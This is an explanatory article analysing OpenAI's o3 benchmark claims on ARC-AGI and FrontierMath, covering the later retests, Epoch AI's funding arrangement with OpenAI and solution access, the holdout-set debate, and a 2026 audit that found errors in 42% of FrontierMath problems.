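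Chollet did not think that o3 was an artificial general intelligence. The model still failed about 9% of the public tasks with 1,024 attempts at each, including some that people find easy. He thought it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. He would consider general intelligence achieved when no one could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he called o3 "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" on X, but said that AGI had not arrived.

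Chollet's explanation of how o3 worked was more speculative, as he acknowledged. He suggested that the model searched through many possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game. He thought this explained why a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, disagreed, arguing that o1 and o3 could simply be single language models writing out their reasoning from start to finish. A puzzle took 57 million tokens because the system attempted it 1,024 times, so the total isn't evidence for Chollet's explanation, though it doesn't rule out a search within each attempt.

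Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" in New Scientist's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*. But he warned against drawing conclusions without knowing more about how o1 and o3 worked. In a passage that Kowatek reposted, he said that commercial AI systems still lacked episodic memory, planning, logical reasoning and, above all, metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Chollet judged systems by what they could do, so a high enough score might satisfy him but not Dietterich, who looked for the components of a mind.

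Mitchell questioned whether o3 had solved the puzzles by the kind of abstraction they were meant to measure. She recalled a neural network that had become very good at Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played much worse. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle. To find out whether o3 was different, she proposed testing it on variations of the same puzzle and on the same concept in other settings. The December test included neither. Chollet himself gave a reason to doubt the benchmark. A large combination of competition programs that used little computing power could already score 81% on the private tasks, though nobody thought those programs had general intelligence.

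The next day, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* that OpenAI had shown a carefully curated demonstration and given outsiders no chance to try the model. His complaint is weaker for the ARC test, where an outside group used unpublished puzzles, than for the other results on the charts.

### The retest of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize published new results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On the same semi-private set, the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out in March, it scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

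At high effort the model timed out or failed to respond on most tasks. It answered 37 and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Depending on the other 63, its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The lower part of that range is more plausible, because the answers that came back first were more often right and weaker settings also tended to fail the tasks it didn't answer. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

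OpenAI confirmed that it had not put the December model on sale. ARC Prize listed five differences:

1. Released o3 was a different model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller.
2. It accepted images, while o3-preview worked only with text.
3. It could not use as much test-time compute as o3-preview.
4. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, although it had probably come across some of them online.
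5. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

On the fourth point, the April post says loosely that o3-preview had trained on 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeated this. Taken literally, this wording would mean the model had trained on some of the test questions. The December report is more precise and refers only to the public training set.

The foundation's later test used a different model with less compute, so both sets of scores can be correct. Refuting the December result would have required a lower score from o3-preview under the same conditions. The ARC training, the number of attempts and the size of the model all differed, so no one can say how much of the drop to 53% came from each. The 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 does not directly test Chollet's forecast, which was about o3-preview.

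The retest matters most to people who had taken the December scores as a preview of a product. Altman had told them that "full o3" would follow within weeks, and they had little reason to expect a different model under the same name. The model they could buy in April scored below both December results, 75.7% and 87.5%. It was still much better at these puzzles than o1, which had reached 32% at its highest setting, and it was far cheaper to run than o3-preview.

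### ARC-AGI scores in 2026

Both grid-puzzle benchmarks have since been beaten. In the foundation's 2025 competition, the best program scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks at $0.20 per task, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Chen's system ran offline, unlike o3-preview.

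ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. The later GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

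OpenAI had pressed for this kind of scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model did badly. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score, and models can rank differently on each. In the December results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its developer's preferred scaffold and 70.3% with the standard one, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 97.5% to 49.8%. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas.

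## The o3 score on FrontierMath, measured by OpenAI on a benchmark it had funded

On the last stream, shortly before Greg Kamradt announced the ARC-AGI result, Mark Chen presented o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, had built the benchmark, but OpenAI ran this test itself. Chen did not mention that OpenAI had also paid for the problems and had access to solutions.

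### How FrontierMath works

Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch has published only twelve of them, to keep the rest out of models' training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. In 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics. About a quarter of the original problems belonged to the easiest tier, so a model could in principle score about 25% without solving any of the harder ones.

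In Epoch's standard test, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer. The answer is a short Python function that typically returns a large whole number or a complicated exact expression. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*. Models could use up to 100,000 tokens on each problem until November 2025, when Epoch raised the limit to a million because models increasingly ran out.

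A model is very unlikely to guess answers of this kind correctly, but it doesn't have to prove them. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, noted that models had solved both with numerical shortcuts he had not intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### What OpenAI claimed on 20 December

Chen called FrontierMath the toughest mathematical benchmark and said that every available model scored below 2%. According to Coconote's machine transcript, he then said of o3 that "in aggressive test time settings we're able to get over 25%". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's chart showed 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best. Some later articles, including *Nobody’s Perfect*, quote Chen as saying "We're seeing [internally]", but the bracketed word is a journalist's addition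 and is not in the transcript. Chen did not directly say that OpenAI had run the test, though viewers could have guessed it from "we're".

The bar for o3 had two shades, and Chen gave only the higher value. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later pointed out that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Glazer wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant, but suggested some combination of extreme compute, tools, a better scaffold and majority voting. Elsewhere in the stream, Hongyu Ren apparently explained that the solid bars on a different chart showed single attempts. If the FrontierMath chart followed the same convention, o3 got about 10% on one attempt and 25.2% with much more help.

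This makes the comparison with 2.0% less impressive. The older figure came from Epoch's preliminary tests of ordinary models, not from a run with "aggressive" settings. The lower o3 score is roughly five times that figure, while the headline score is almost thirteen times as high. A fivefold improvement was still a large advance on problems that other models could rarely solve.

### Who paid for the problems and who could see them

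Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

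The public learned of OpenAI's involvement in stages. Epoch's paper introducing the benchmark, published on 7 November 2024, did not name OpenAI. On 20 December, a few hours before the o3 stream, Epoch posted a new version in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

In January 2025, a pseudonymous writer drew attention to the arrangement in an online post, complaining that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email, so they had good reason to think that no AI company would see their work.

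Critics worried that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the solutions, which would make the score meaningless. They also worried that the company could benefit without training on the problems, because a developer that can run a hard benchmark whenever it likes can try out many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Some contributors had presumably hoped to help outsiders monitor AI progress, and might not have agreed to help one company speed it up.

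Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied with an apology. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing both who was paying and OpenAI's access to much of the data. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, but had not done so systematically or named the lab. He thought Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

In a clarification later that month, Epoch described the restriction more narrowly, acknowledging that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company had sponsored the project. Epoch needed permission only to make OpenAI's involvement public, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The two accounts are compatible, but together they leave Epoch with less of an excuse. Although the contract explains why Epoch could not name OpenAI, it does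 not explain why many contributors never heard that any AI company was involved, or why Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in December but OpenAI's access to the solutions only in January.

Epoch promised to give future contributors this information before they took part. It has since been more open about funding in at least one case, disclosing alongside its Grok 4 results that xAI, the model's developer, had paid for the evaluation.

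### OpenAI's defence and the missing holdout test

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. If true, this answers both worries. The dates make his claim more believable, because Epoch was still assembling the benchmark in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December. But outsiders could not check it, and several people asked why Epoch had not got the promise in writing.

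Glazer thought the score was legitimate, but said in a comment quoted by The Decoder that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". He also argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results, but a record score brings publicity and investment. A stronger argument is that a faked score would have embarrassed OpenAI once customers could use the model, and many of its employees could have exposed it.

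The independent evaluation was supposed to use a holdout set. Besiroglu at first wrote as though it existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch AI then explained that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A model trained on the solutions to the other 250 problems would probably do noticeably worse on those 50, so comparing its scores on the two sets could have revealed such training.

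Epoch does not appear to have published such a comparison for o3. It could not have tested the unreleased o3-preview without OpenAI's help. For later models, it has published results on Tier 4, where OpenAI can see the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had held out. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%) and 5 of the other 28 (18%). Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting".

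A model that had memorised the solutions should indeed have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. But such a big difference in the opposite direction suggests the held-out problems were easier, which could hide a small unfair advantage. Running another company's model on the same two groups of problems would help separate these effects. In any case, these results come from models released more than seven months after OpenAI announced o3, and from problems that Epoch added later.

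### Why Epoch measured about 10%

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The released o3 scored about 10%, behind the smaller o4-mini and slightly behind o3-mini. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* pointed out that this result did not mean OpenAI had lied, because the lower score on OpenAI's December chart matched Epoch's.

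| Model | OpenAI's lower score | OpenAI's higher score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 10% (o3-preview) | 25.2% (o3-preview) | about 10% (released o3) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% or less | 32%, with a Python tool | 11% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's tests, but that the gap may be due to OpenAI using a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. The gap may also be due to Epoch testing the released o3 rather than o3-preview.

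The choice of problems probably explains little. Epoch used 290 problems, and thought OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Suppose the larger set included those 180 and o3 failed every one of the other 110. It would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. (No whole number of correct answers out of 180 rounds to 25.2%, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.)

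The change of model is not a sufficient explanation either, and may not be needed. OpenAI's two December scores were both for o3-preview, presumably on the same problems, yet they differed by about as much as OpenAI's headline score and Epoch's. Something about how OpenAI ran the model must have made that difference. The o3-mini results also support this. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11% for that model, which was publicly available, a larger gap than the one for o3.

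That leaves compute and the scaffold. OpenAI attributed o3-mini's 32% to a Python tool, but Epoch's standard scaffold also lets models run Python, so access to the tool can't be the whole reason. Extra attempts clearly help. o3-mini solved 20% of the problems when it had eight tries at each, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) shows the same effect for the later GPT-5, though with diminishing returns:

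| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

These figures overstate what a vote could achieve, because they count a problem as solved even if the model gave the right answer once and 31 different wrong ones. Longer reasoning on each attempt probably also mattered. Glazer read the working from the high-scoring o3-mini run and described it as extremely long. The model repeatedly caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Epoch's limit of 100,000 tokens could have cut such reasoning short, but GPT-5's score rose only from 25% to 29% when Epoch later gave it ten times as many tokens.

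OpenAI therefore most likely got the higher score by combining far more compute with a better scaffold. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, because the company did not publish its settings. Chen accurately described the settings as aggressive, but viewers could not have known from this that ordinary settings would cut the score by more than half. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from these models.

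Even specialists read too much into o3's FrontierMath score. The day after the announcement, Glazer expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires written proofs. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini had a similarly high FrontierMath score when it came out but was nowhere near that standard.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

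When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. On 11 May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch published a corrected version on 12 June.

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
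| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch had thus found errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, six times its original estimate. An error could lie in the question, the stored answer or the grading program. In one public problem that Epoch had fixed in January, several models had correctly answered the question as written, with 281718171540, but were marked wrong because the question contained a mistake. All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

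This suggests that the 25.2% score understated what o3-preview could do. If 42% of OpenAI's problems were also faulty, and o3-preview could score only on the sound ones, it solved about 43% of those (25.2 out of every 58). That is a rough upper estimate, since a model can sometimes get a point on a badly worded problem. The same errors affected the 2.0% score and Epoch's 10%, so they don't explain the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results.

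The audit also doesn't directly show whether OpenAI used the solutions, but it makes a test possible. OpenAI could check how many of o3-preview's points came from problems whose stored answers later proved wrong. A model that had memorised the solutions would repeat those wrong answers, while one that solved the problems itself should rarely reach them. A few matches might occur without memorisation, because a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, but a large number would be hard to explain that way.

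There is no corrected score for o3-preview. For the released o3, Epoch AI's *o3* now gives 33% on what appears to be the corrected version of Tiers 1–3, compared with 15% for o1. Epoch AI's *o4-mini* gives that model 36%. The corrections alone probably don't explain o3's rise from 10% to 33%. o3 solved about 29 problems in April 2025, and 33% of the current unpublished set is about 94. To gain 65 problems from corrections alone, it would have had to solve more than half of the 123 that Epoch repaired, although it had solved fewer than a fifth of the others. The larger token limit or other changes to the test probably helped too. The 33% is higher than OpenAI's 25.2% but doesn't confirm it, because it comes from a different model tested on different problems under different rules.

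Newer models score close to the maximum on the benchmark. When Epoch released the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* also ranked GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, which combines several benchmarks. Epoch now ranks the released o3 83rd of 240 models on its general index.

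OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* noted in November 2026. Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, largely avoids this issue. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026, so Epoch had no solutions to share with a sponsor. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
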